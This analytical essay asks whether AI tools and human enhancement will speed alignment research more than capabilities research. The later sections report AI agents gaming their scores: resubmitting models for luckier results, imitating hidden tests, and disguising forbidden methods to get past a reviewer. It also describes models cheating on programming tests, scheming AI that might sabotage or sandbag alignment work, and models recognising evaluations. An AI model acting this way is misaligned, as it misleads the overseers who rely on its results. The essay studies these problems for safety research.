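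These results contradict the popular idea that intelligence stops mattering above an IQ of about 120. They are weaker evidence about conceptual alignment research. Patents and papers show that someone produced work that examiners or reviewers accepted, often in fields where experiments could expose mistakes, but not that they can recognise a bad argument when no experiment is available. Patents and papers would also predict success in capabilities research at least as well as in alignment. People born with high ability may also differ in other ways from people who gain it through enhancement.

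Research on bias gives a more direct reason for doubt. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found in 2012 that people with higher cognitive ability were just as likely to see others as more biased than themselves, if anything slightly more. Stanovich and his colleagues have also found that intelligence does little to stop people from favouring evidence for their own side. Most of this research tested people in the ordinary range of ability, where greater intelligence doesn't reliably bring the self-correction that MIRI wants. The pattern could change far above that range, and MIRI's hope depends on such a change.

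A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* similarly argued that strategic competence may have surprisingly little to do with intelligence. Their reason was that millions of people have an IQ above 145, yet almost none are trying to reduce the risk from AI, even now that it is widely known. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since people may understand a risk and still prefer other work.

Benson-Tilsen answers in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that wisdom and judgement are themselves difficult cognitive tasks, so they should improve with more brainpower. That is plausible, but the improvement could be small. If patience with hard problems had a correlation of 0.2 with IQ, people 50 points (3.3 standard deviations) above average in IQ would on average be only about 0.7 standard deviations above average in patience. Enhancement would raise patience that much only if it changed causes that the two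 traits share. *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see*, a call for projects on strong enhancement, also welcomes projects that would help to measure and raise qualities such as wisdom and sanity.

### General ability still needs a way to find mistakes

One clear attraction of enhancing researchers is that it doesn't require anyone to score alignment work. AI systems tend to improve most at tasks their developers can score, and nobody can score the most important work in alignment. But people who do well on one type of mental test tend to do well on others, including tests they have never practised. Psychologists call what these tests have in common general intelligence. A person with more of it can hold more of an argument in mind and see further into its consequences, whatever the subject.

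But enhancement still has a measured target. Researchers build polygenic scores for intelligence from test results or years of schooling, and supporters hope that the gains will carry over to very different work. That hope is reasonable for ordinary differences in ability but less secure for extreme gains, partly because psychologists have found that scores on different mental tests are less closely related among people of high ability. Making someone who is already brilliant even better at IQ tests may therefore improve their philosophical judgement less than the ordinary correlation suggests.

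Smarter researchers also need something to check their ideas against, or they can't tell when they are wrong. Mathematicians can look for a gap in a proof, and philosophers can look for a case in which a principle gives an absurd result. Alignment researchers can do both, and can test parts of a theory on existing AI systems. Smarter people should get more out of these checks, because they will notice subtler contradictions and think of better experiments. However, a valid proof about an AI system can reach a false conclusion if its description of the system is wrong, and such a description may contain no contradictions.

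Critics can catch some of what one person misses, especially if they don't share the same blind spots. Benson-Tilsen worries that a close-knit first group of enhanced people might make similar mistakes and be less inclined to correct each other. Capabilities researchers are less exposed to this problem because test scores will usually show when a whole team is wrong about a new design.

### What the reversal test shows

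Some supporters of enhancement think the burden of proof belongs to the other side. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) asks people who oppose raising intelligence whether safely lowering it would be good. Most would say no, so they must believe that any change from the present level, up or down, would make things worse. LessWrong's *reversal test* quotes the argument that only a few possible levels can be better than those near them, so anyone who thinks the present level is one of these few should explain why.

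Bostrom and Ord suspect that many objections to enhancement come from a bias toward whatever already exists. One study they describe compared two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a reliable supply and one with a much less reliable supply. Both groups chose among the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of each group preferred what they already had, and fewer than 6% preferred what the other group had.

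Benson-Tilsen's argument that greater intelligence probably reduces the risk from AI applies this test. The test is useful against vague unease about change, but opponents can meet its challenge, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge. Benson-Tilsen suggests they could argue that today's laws and institutions have adapted to people of today's intelligence, so a rapid change could weaken society's ability to control dangerous technology. The philosopher Steve Clarke argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016) that Bostrom and Ord missed another way for opponents to meet the burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

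Some people could answer yes to the reversed question. If slower research gives alignment a better chance, as Yudkowsky argued slower economic growth would, then a slightly less intelligent world might be safer because it would take longer to build dangerous AI. They may be mistaken, but their answer doesn't show a bias toward the status quo.

Even a successful reversal test would not show whether enhancement speeds up alignment research more than capabilities research. Enhancement could speed up capabilities research more and still lower the overall risk, if smarter leaders recognised the danger and stopped in time.

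## Would AI research tools help alignment more than capabilities?

AI systems improve fastest at tasks where success is easy to check. To train a model to program, for example, a developer has it attempt a problem many times, runs automatic tests on each attempt, and adjusts the model to make it more likely to repeat what passed. The tests take little effort to run, so the developer can do this on a huge scale. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether an argument about superintelligence is sound.

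Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that checking matters even without this kind of training. Developers who can tell good work from bad can try different tools and instructions and keep whatever helps. If they can't, the model may flatter their existing opinions or cheat without their noticing. They may also not know what to make of its work.

### Three grades of research

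Carlsmith sorts research into three grades by how people evaluate it. The easiest to evaluate is "number go up" work, where researchers try to improve a precise measure, such as how well a model predicts text from the internet. Capabilities researchers have many such measures, and alignment researchers have some, including how often a model cheats on tests or flatters its users. Chen and colleagues built agents that worked on alignment problems of this kind, but they caution that the agents' success may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

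The middle grade is normal science, which for Carlsmith includes biology, physics and mathematics. Its questions are vaguer, such as whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means, but scientists have still made clear progress and often agree. Carlsmith credits this to experiments, which test ideas against data, and to formal methods such as proof. Fields with less of either tend to struggle more. For example, neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments.

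Carlsmith puts a lot of alignment research in this middle grade. For example, one team trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways too. Other researchers can repeat that experiment, change the training data and look inside the models. He considers this kind of alignment research unusually well placed among the sciences, because its experiments run at computer speed and researchers have good access to what they are studying. The experiments also often need much less computing power than capabilities experiments.

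Conceptual research is the hardest to evaluate, because people can do so only by thinking and arguing. Carlsmith's examples from outside AI are philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where disagreements last much longer than in the sciences. The grade depends on how people can check the work, not on how much insight it took. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Some work moves between grades. The idea that a model might deceive its developers during training began as theory, and researchers can now test parts of it on real models.

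By this classification, AI tools should help experimental alignment research about as much as they help similar capabilities research. Any large difference would arise because capabilities research has more metrics to improve and alignment research has more conceptual work. Carlsmith isn't sure that AI will be bad at conceptual work. By 2025, he found the best models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and conceptual research doesn't have to wait for experiments to finish.

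### A forecast for ten research areas

In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, Jan Wehner tries to forecast which areas of AI research AI will first speed up tenfold. To show why the order matters, he imagines capabilities research reaching this speed in 2030 and alignment research only in 2032. The two years in between would contain twenty years of capabilities progress at today's pace. In the hypothetical race described earlier, where dangerous AI is ten years away at today's pace, it would arrive after one year, before alignment research had sped up.

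Wehner compares five areas of safety research with five areas of capabilities research. The safety areas are:

- interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model;
- alignment theory;
- scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people check work they couldn't check alone;
- AI control, which tries to prevent harm even from a model that is working against its developers;
- tests for dangerous capabilities.

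Three of the capabilities areas concern how developers make a model: pre-training, in which it learns from a vast amount of data; post-training, which shapes its behaviour afterwards; and generating training data. The other two are efficiency, which means making models cheaper to train and use, and agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks.

He rates each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher ratings for areas that AI could speed up more easily. An area rates higher if its tasks are short, if it needs engineering more than insight, if AI has plenty of papers and code to learn from, and if people can easily check success. It also rates higher if it needs labour more than computing power, if scheming AI is unlikely to disrupt it, and if companies have a strong incentive to automate it. A scheming AI secretly pursues its own aims, which might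 include sabotaging research.

To produce the ratings, Wehner skimmed papers and read AI-generated reports on the daily work in each area. He counted papers on Google Scholar and had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 rate ten papers per area for how much insight they needed. He also asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to rate every area on every factor. His judgement makes up five-eighths of each final rating, and the models' ratings make up the rest. He then averaged the final ratings, weighting each factor by its importance.

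| Area (S = safety, C = capabilities) | Short tasks | Engineering over insight | Data | Ease of checking | Labour over computing power | Low scheming risk | Company incentive | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (C) | 7.5 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 7.5 | 6.6 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 7.35 |
| Efficiency (C) | 6.1 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 9.1 | 5.3 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 7.09 |
| Data generation (C) | 6.1 | 8.9 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 6.22 |
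| Post-training (C) | 5.0 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 7.4 | 4.4 | 7.0 | 9.4 | 6.21 |
| Dangerous-capability tests (S) | 7.6 | 7.6 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 7.6 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 5.93 |
| AI control (S) | 6.3 | 6.1 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 8.1 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 5.78 |
| Interpretability (S) | 7.6 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 5.53 |
| Pre-training (C) | 3.1 | 6.1 | 7.8 | 7.5 | 2.1 | 9.0 | 9.4 | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight (S) | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.76 |
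| Alignment theory (S) | 2.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4.04 |
| **Safety average** | 5.5 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 8.1 | 1.2 | 4.0 | **5.21** |
| **Capabilities average** | 5.6 | 7.1 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 8.6 | 9.1 | **6.45** |
| Weight | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | |

Four of the five capabilities areas rank above every safety area. The exception is pre-training, where progress depends heavily on computing power. Alignment theory ranks last even though it needs almost no computing power, because it depends on insight and its progress is hard to judge.

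Wehner's safety category includes two areas beyond alignment research. These are tests for dangerous capabilities, which measure what a model could do, and AI control, which limits the damage from a model that may already be misaligned. Without them, the safety average falls to 4.78, which makes the result worse for alignment. However, the scores predict only an order, not how much more capabilities research will speed up than alignment research.

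The weights are a matter of judgement, so it is worth recalculating the averages under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Safety average | Capabilities average |
|---|---|---|
| Wehner's own weights | 5.21 | 6.45 |
| All seven factors count equally | 4.34 | 7.02 |
| Scheming doesn't count | 5.40 | 6.34 |
| Ease of checking doesn't count | 5.94 | 6.02 |
| Weight on labour over computing power rises from 2.5 to 5.44 | 5.94 | 5.94 |
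| Safety is as easy to check as capabilities | 6.39 | 6.45 |
| Safety is as easy to check, and scheming doesn't count | 6.64 | 6.34 |

Raising the weight of "labour over computing power" above about 5.4, from 29% to 47% of the total weight, is the only change to a single weight that reverses the averages. Someone who thinks computing power is by far the tightest limit on capabilities research could defend such a weight. But Wehner notes that extra labour could also help companies get more out of their computing power, for example by designing better experiments.

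The ratings are easier to doubt than the weights, though Wehner is unsure of both. He spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers to take it lightly. He leaves out how easily researchers can divide the work, where they would have to wait for people, what partial automation would do, and whether researchers would move between areas. A large advance in AI might also speed up every area at almost the same time, in which case the order would hardly matter.

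One commenter argued that human-level AI systems may well not be scheming, so Wehner should consider that case separately. Wehner agreed that a more sophisticated model would do so, and said he had already halved the weight he gave to scheming because he was unsure. Leaving that factor out narrows the gap by about a quarter but doesn't close it.

The same commenter made a stronger objection about feedback. If an AI can do most tasks that take a week, developers have to give it tasks of a week or more to tell whether a new version is better. Feedback on capabilities will get slower as AI improves, unless developers find quick tests that predict performance on long tasks. Safety researchers have never been able to run their most direct test, which is to give an AI enough power to take over and see whether it does, so they already rely on indirect tests, many of which are short. The commenter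 accepted that the problem doesn't affect work on efficiency, and that pre-training already has a good quick measure. Still, if safety and capabilities work became equally easy to check and AI systems weren't scheming, AI tools would help safety slightly more.

Another reader objected that Wehner rates capabilities research as mostly engineering because he looks only at work on today's language models and leaves out new ideas on the scale of the transformer. Wehner replied that his forecast becomes much less relevant if AGI comes from a different kind of system. Another commenter suggested asking how useful large amounts of mediocre work would be. A thousand mediocre ideas for pre-training would probably be of little use, but researchers in AI control could learn a lot from a thousand clumsy attempts by an AI to hide a flaw in a program. Wehner agreed that this would favour AI control, but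 said it didn't change his conclusions.

### Feedback that is too dangerous to collect

Wehner's ratings for ease of checking don't distinguish feedback that is hard to get from feedback that is dangerous to get. Charlie Griffin thinks the difference could be decisive. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, he imagines training an AI to make money by rewarding it for the value of a pretend trading account, a real trading account or a whole company. Each measure is closer than the last to what the developers want, but a failure costs them more. Even with a whole company at stake, irresponsible developers could still learn from several failures. In capabilities research, it is hard to tell in advance whether an idea is good, but a good idea eventually raises benchmark scores.

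The most direct test of alignment research would be to deploy a superintelligence and see whether it caused a catastrophe. Safer tests are less direct, and an AI can learn to pass them without doing good research. For example, if developers reward an AI for alignment research that looks good to human reviewers, it may learn to make research look good without making it correct. Griffin claims that developers can measure the success of automated capabilities research without much danger. He doesn't claim that automating it is safe, since it could produce a misaligned AI.

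Griffin thinks the outcome depends on how much experiments on today's models reveal about superhuman ones, and on how abruptly models change from one generation to the next. One reader was reassured that AI has so far improved quickly but continuously, with companies releasing models more often, which makes the gaps between them smaller. Small gaps make it more likely that a method tested on one model will work on the next.

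People also struggle to do alignment research without a measurable goal, so poor feedback puts AI systems at a particular disadvantage only if they depend on good feedback more than people do. Current training methods suggest that they do.

### Mistakes that reviewers are likely to miss

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could make developers confident that a dangerous model is safe, even if no AI is trying to deceive them. They imagine developers using each generation of AI agents to help judge whether the next is safe to deploy, which produces an overall estimate of the probability that the new model is scheming. If the estimate is much too low, they may deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

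Making that estimate involves what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A task is fuzzy if it has no clear standard of success, and hard to supervise if human judgement goes wrong on it in systematic ways. One example is deciding what honesty tests on today's models show about a more capable model. Recognising a bus in a photograph is also fuzzy, because people would struggle to write down the rule they use, but it is easy to supervise because they do it reliably.

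Human scientists make such errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and physicists gave up the idea only after experiments and Einstein's special relativity undermined it. They could correct the mistake because they could keep testing their ideas. Alignment researchers may not get that chance, and the paper gives four main reasons to expect that mistakes by AI would be harder to catch than mistakes by people.

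First, training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Second, AI systems make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent testing whether another model is scheming might put the word "scheming" in the name of the test file, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model. Third, future agents may rely on concepts or arguments that no human reviewer can follow.

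The last reason is that copies of one model, or models with similar training, are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten studies all find a new model safe, and each has a one-in-five chance of missing real scheming. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it about once in ten million times. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and would all miss the scheming if it were false, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents can produce far more research than people. Reviewers then have less time for each result and more hidden connections to find.

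Bowkis and colleagues accept that people can still catch many of today's AI errors fairly easily. Their argument is mainly a prediction about harder tasks and more capable agents, and direct evidence for it will be hard to get because researchers can't count errors that nobody has found. If they are right, added AI labour could not only waste effort but also produce a convincing false assurance that leads a company to deploy a model it would otherwise have held back. The race model leaves out this risk because it assumes that every extra researcher brings alignment closer.

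Choosing human judges more carefully and structuring their deliberation could help, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that it would be enough. One of two more ambitious remedies they consider is to train agents on a related task that people can check, and hope that the ability carries over. For example, an agent might get better at designing honesty tests by learning to predict the results of existing ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, new tests based on what the agent learned from them won't either. Developers also can't confirm that the ability carried over unless they can judge the harder task.

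The other remedy is scalable oversight. In one version, two AI systems debate a claim until they narrow their disagreement to a single point that a human judge can settle. This works best if the claim breaks into steps that each have a clear answer. But safety questions often break into smaller questions that still need judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another. Someone then has to combine the answers, and existing methods don't properly account for the connections between them.

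Both problems can be studied experimentally. Researchers could give non-experts AI help with questions that otherwise only experts can judge, and see whether they reach the experts' answers. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check. A separate agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from those studies, which would show how much information they had kept.

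### Institutions as the bottleneck

All of these arguments concern what AI can do and what people can check. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues instead that structural barriers are the main obstacle to alignment research, and that useful progress on automated alignment depends on building institutional capacity. It criticises the assumption that the main obstacle is a lack of AI capability. On that assumption, more capable AI would make alignment research more productive just as the danger grew, so some researchers and forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

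If AI can't speed up half of alignment work, such as finding qualified reviewers or getting a company to act on a worrying result, then by Amdahl's law even infinitely fast AI research would only double the field's overall pace. Capabilities research has institutional limits too, but frontier developers have strong commercial reasons to remove them. Wehner rates companies' incentive to automate capabilities research at 9.1 on average, compared with 4.0 for safety research.

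Carlsmith notes that alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work for AI to learn from and few experts to give it feedback. AI systems also tend to be much better at a task when someone has done the tedious work of building the right tools and training for it, which alignment still lacks. Wehner suggests that safety researchers start preparing now by writing detailed project proposals for AI to carry out, publishing their failed experiments and building software that can take advantage of each new model. He also wants companies to reserve computing power for safety research and give safety researchers early access to new models.

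People can do all of this without first discovering how to evaluate conceptual research, which makes it the most tractable of the obstacles. But institutions take time to build. If most alignment work will happen within a period of 6 to 12 months, anyone who waits for that period to begin before building one will probably be too late.

### Why some researchers are optimistic

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem increasingly looks solvable. In early 2025 he was worried because companies were using much more reinforcement learning, and several of the resulting models cheated on programming tests or lied often. Over the next six months, Anthropic measured a marked improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, behaved much better than the models released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, behaved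 better still.

To measure this, Anthropic has one AI agent put a model in difficult situations, such as an imminent shutdown that the model could prevent by harming people. A second AI judges how the model behaved. Leike calls the method very imperfect but the best available. One worry is that models behave well because they recognise a test. Anthropic found a dataset that was causing much of this recognition in Opus 4.5. After Anthropic removed it, the model recognised fewer tests and also behaved better. Leike concludes that recognising tests explains only a small part of the improvement.

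Like Carlsmith, he wants to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher first and leave superintelligence to it. He argues that human researchers could check its work because it would be working at their level in their own field. He believes such a model is close. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and could run standard experiments with little help. In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If they judged this correctly, the tools made the remaining staff at least 11 to 33% more productive. That is far short of tenfold, and the poll didn't cover capabilities teams.

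Leike recognises that automated alignment research is itself a hard fuzzy task, but he thinks researchers can break off large parts and measure them. One measure is "performance gap recovered". Researchers train a strong model using answers from a weaker one, as people may someday have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. They then compare the strong model with its weak supervisor and with a version of itself that learned from correct answers:

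performance gap recovered = (result with weak supervision − weak model's result) / (result with correct answers − weak model's result)

A score of 1 means the strong model did as well as if it had learned from correct answers, and a score of 0 means it did no better than its supervisor. A reader objected that researchers can calculate this score without capturing the problem they care about. For research without such a measure, Leike suggests letting models try many ideas, keeping the most interesting results and repeating those experiments many times.

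He adds that decisions requiring research taste take only a small fraction of his team's time. If they took 5%, automating everything else could in principle make the team twenty times as fast. But the time a decision takes is a poor guide to its importance. A team that quickly chooses the wrong question can waste all the work that follows, and repeating an experiment many times won't reveal this mistake.

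Leike acknowledges that Anthropic spent much of 2025 trying to improve oversight of hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. He says today's researchers are working "on easy mode" because they can still understand what their models produce, and that aligning AI that exceeds human ability is unsolved. Later evidence is less encouraging than his essay. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, tried to cheat in 45% of attempts at impossible programming tasks.

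Carlsmith is optimistic for a different reason. He thinks companies will have a commercial incentive to solve many of the same evaluation problems. An AI that cheats on programming tests is a nuisance to capabilities researchers too. Businesses would also pay for AI that can design good products, plan a strategy or find cancer treatments, and people can't quickly score its work on those tasks either. He expects that by the time AI can do biology or physics at the level of top experts, developers will have methods that also work for experimental alignment research.

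Carlsmith also thinks that automated experimental research could help with conceptual research. Researchers could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. They could also train a model on easy problems and measure how well it does on harder ones that people can still check, to learn what to expect on problems that nobody can check. He is cautiously optimistic that, with enough such experiments, developers could build an AI that does every part of alignment research well without first making major conceptual advances.

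This reassurance has limits, most of which Carlsmith names. Companies may automate capabilities research first and leave biology until much later, when little time remains for alignment. They may also get around the evaluation problem by training ever more powerful models on tasks they can score, until the models are generally capable enough to do the tasks they can't. Alignment researchers would then get good help only from systems that are already more dangerous. Methods that work well enough for commercial products may also be too unreliable for deciding whether a model could cause a catastrophe.

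Commercial solutions would also help capabilities research, so they could speed up alignment without helping it gain on capabilities. Carlsmith's comparison with other sciences also depends on AI systems putting the same effort into each. A scheming AI could do excellent biology and capabilities research while holding back its best alignment work, so its success in those fields would not be evidence that developers could trust its alignment work.

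## What has AI research labour achieved so far on each side?

By late 2026, AI agents had outperformed experienced people on narrow research tasks in both alignment and capabilities. Outside those tasks, the evidence is stronger for capabilities. Independent reviewers concluded that AI was speeding up the development of Anthropic's models, while the alignment successes mostly involve small models or tests that the agents were trying to pass. Nearly all the figures come from Anthropic, which sells the models it is measuring.

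### Ten known alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues tested automated researchers on ten faults in AI models, including giving in to a user's mistaken belief, lying under pressure, obeying instructions hidden in a document and answering confidently without knowing the answer. The faulty models had roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), making them far smaller than frontier models.

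For each fault, four AI "librarians" first surveyed earlier research. Five agents then worked on the fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the survey and the other agents' results, then chose a training method. It had to describe the method in a short paper before seeing any score, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. Another copy of Claude read the code and rejected any method that used test questions or copied answers from a stronger model. If the method passed, the agent used it to train the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one chip, then sent the model to a separate program for scoring.

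On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (trained model's result − untrained model's result) / (perfect result − untrained model's result)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five tests. If a method closed 90% of the gap on one test, 30% on another and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 40% but the geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by fixing only the easiest test.

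For each fault, Chen and colleagues kept one more test that the agents never saw. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten of these hidden tests. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and almost always held in conversations where another AI invented new situations to provoke the fault. This is good evidence that the agents changed the models' behaviour and didn't just learn to pass particular tests.

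The repairs seem to have made the models worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, but their samples were so small that a drop of less than about 11 points could pass. In the version of the study on its website, Anthropic reports that instruction-following fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. None of these drops was statistically clear on its own, but a drop in all ten cases suggests that the effect is real. A company would have to eliminate it before using the methods in a product.

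### How the agents compared with people

Twenty-eight researchers supplied 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. They had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea.

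Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, but couldn't see its score and try again. The agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods. Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the winner is. For example, if 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. The comparison with the untrained model avoids this problem because it used hidden tests, but the comparison with people used the scores that the agents were trying to raise.

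Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They also note that researchers at frontier developers, with more time and stronger incentives, might have done better. They conclude that people could choose the tests, let agents find promising methods and then refine the results.

Low cost is a large part of the agents' appeal. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $128, and one person working for eight hours would cost $1,200. The $4 excludes the chips used for training and the work of choosing and checking the tests, but even several times that price would be low.

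In 30 further runs, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. But both groups had read the same survey of human research and relied on it heavily. Of their methods for reducing flattery, 98% followed one established approach, in which a model learns from its own unflattering answers. The agents were very good at adapting and tuning known ideas. That skill is useful in empirical alignment research, but it is little evidence that they could come up with the new concepts MIRI thinks alignment needs.

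Chen and colleagues also caught the agents trying to cheat in 39 of 1,601 methods, which they excluded. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. Others made training data that imitated a test, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only the lucky resubmissions ever worked. The researchers caution that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

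### From small models to production models

Chen and colleagues also ran an early trial on a much larger model, asking Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. That version had received some alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally gives. Sonnet 5 scored slightly lower than Opus 4.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, so the trial resembled the plan of having each generation of AI align a slightly stronger one.

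In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 chose the data to improve performance on this same kind of audit, which covered only the ten known faults. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the repairs would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

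An earlier experiment transferred less well to a production model. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. Both models were small, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The results were scored from 0 to 1 on "performance gap recovered", the measure Leike recommends.

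Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing and model fees. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, compared with 112 for the two researchers if they worked eight-hour days. The agents were also free to invent new methods and could submit as many answers for scoring as they liked.

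Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on different tasks. The best one worked on both mathematics and programming, but the other worked only on mathematics. They also applied one of the agents' best methods, which had scored 0.78 in the original setting, to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they didn't extract the model's knowledge well enough, and they hadn't yet tried several better ways of doing so. The problem may lie more in that attempt than in the method, but the result shows that a near-perfect score on small models doesn't guarantee progress on large ones.

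Some of the agents' shortcuts could raise the score without any progress on learning from a weak supervisor. On mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On programming questions, they grouped solutions by which AI had written them and worked out which groups were usually right. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing measures that agents can't game.

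They also found that giving each agent a different starting direction produced faster progress and a higher final score. Agents without assigned directions soon settled on a few familiar approaches. Chen and colleagues found no such benefit when they tried something similar, so it is unclear how much human direction will matter, even for problems where results can be scored.

### Faster code

Anthropic has an equally narrow test for capabilities work. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

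The 52-fold speed-up in this test depends on how much waste the original code contained, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a speed-up in real-world training. The test is most useful for comparing successive models on the same task.

Anthropic also reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its main codebase in May 2026, and that a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of that year as in 2024. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code rather than their value. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they could produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

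Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tracks how much of its research AI does, on a scale from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works without people. The scale comes from Epoch AI, which used it in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* to rate more than sixty AI research tasks by its own judgement of how far current AI automates each one. At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj, in *AI is now building AI* (2026), reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development at this level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. At level 3, AI does large chunks of the work under close direction, and more than 90% of the work was at this level or above. None of the measured work was fully autonomous.

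The Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic made the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of the work Claude did.

Even if the ratings are right, they measure who does the work, not how much faster it goes. If the 26% represented working time, and AI reduced that time to zero while nothing else changed, research would go only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The speedup could be larger if AI also helps with the other 74%, or smaller if people spend a long time supervising. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) presents the index alongside measures of oversight and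 computing power, but the 26% is a single figure for AI research and development, so it can't show whether alignment or capabilities work has gained more.

### Are the models improving faster?

The best evidence on that question comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's main finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that a faster increase in training compute didn't cause this. It concludes that AI caused most of the acceleration, mainly by assisting human researchers who remained in control.

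The pace rose by 90%. If AI caused more than half of that increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to at least about 1.45 times its earlier level. This estimate is very uncertain, because the same calculation gives 1.25 times at the bottom of METR's interval and 1.9 times at the top.

Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, but the company's models were improving less than twice as fast as before. Staff may have overestimated their own gains, as METR has found elsewhere. Both figures could also be roughly right, because a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments and decide which ones to run.

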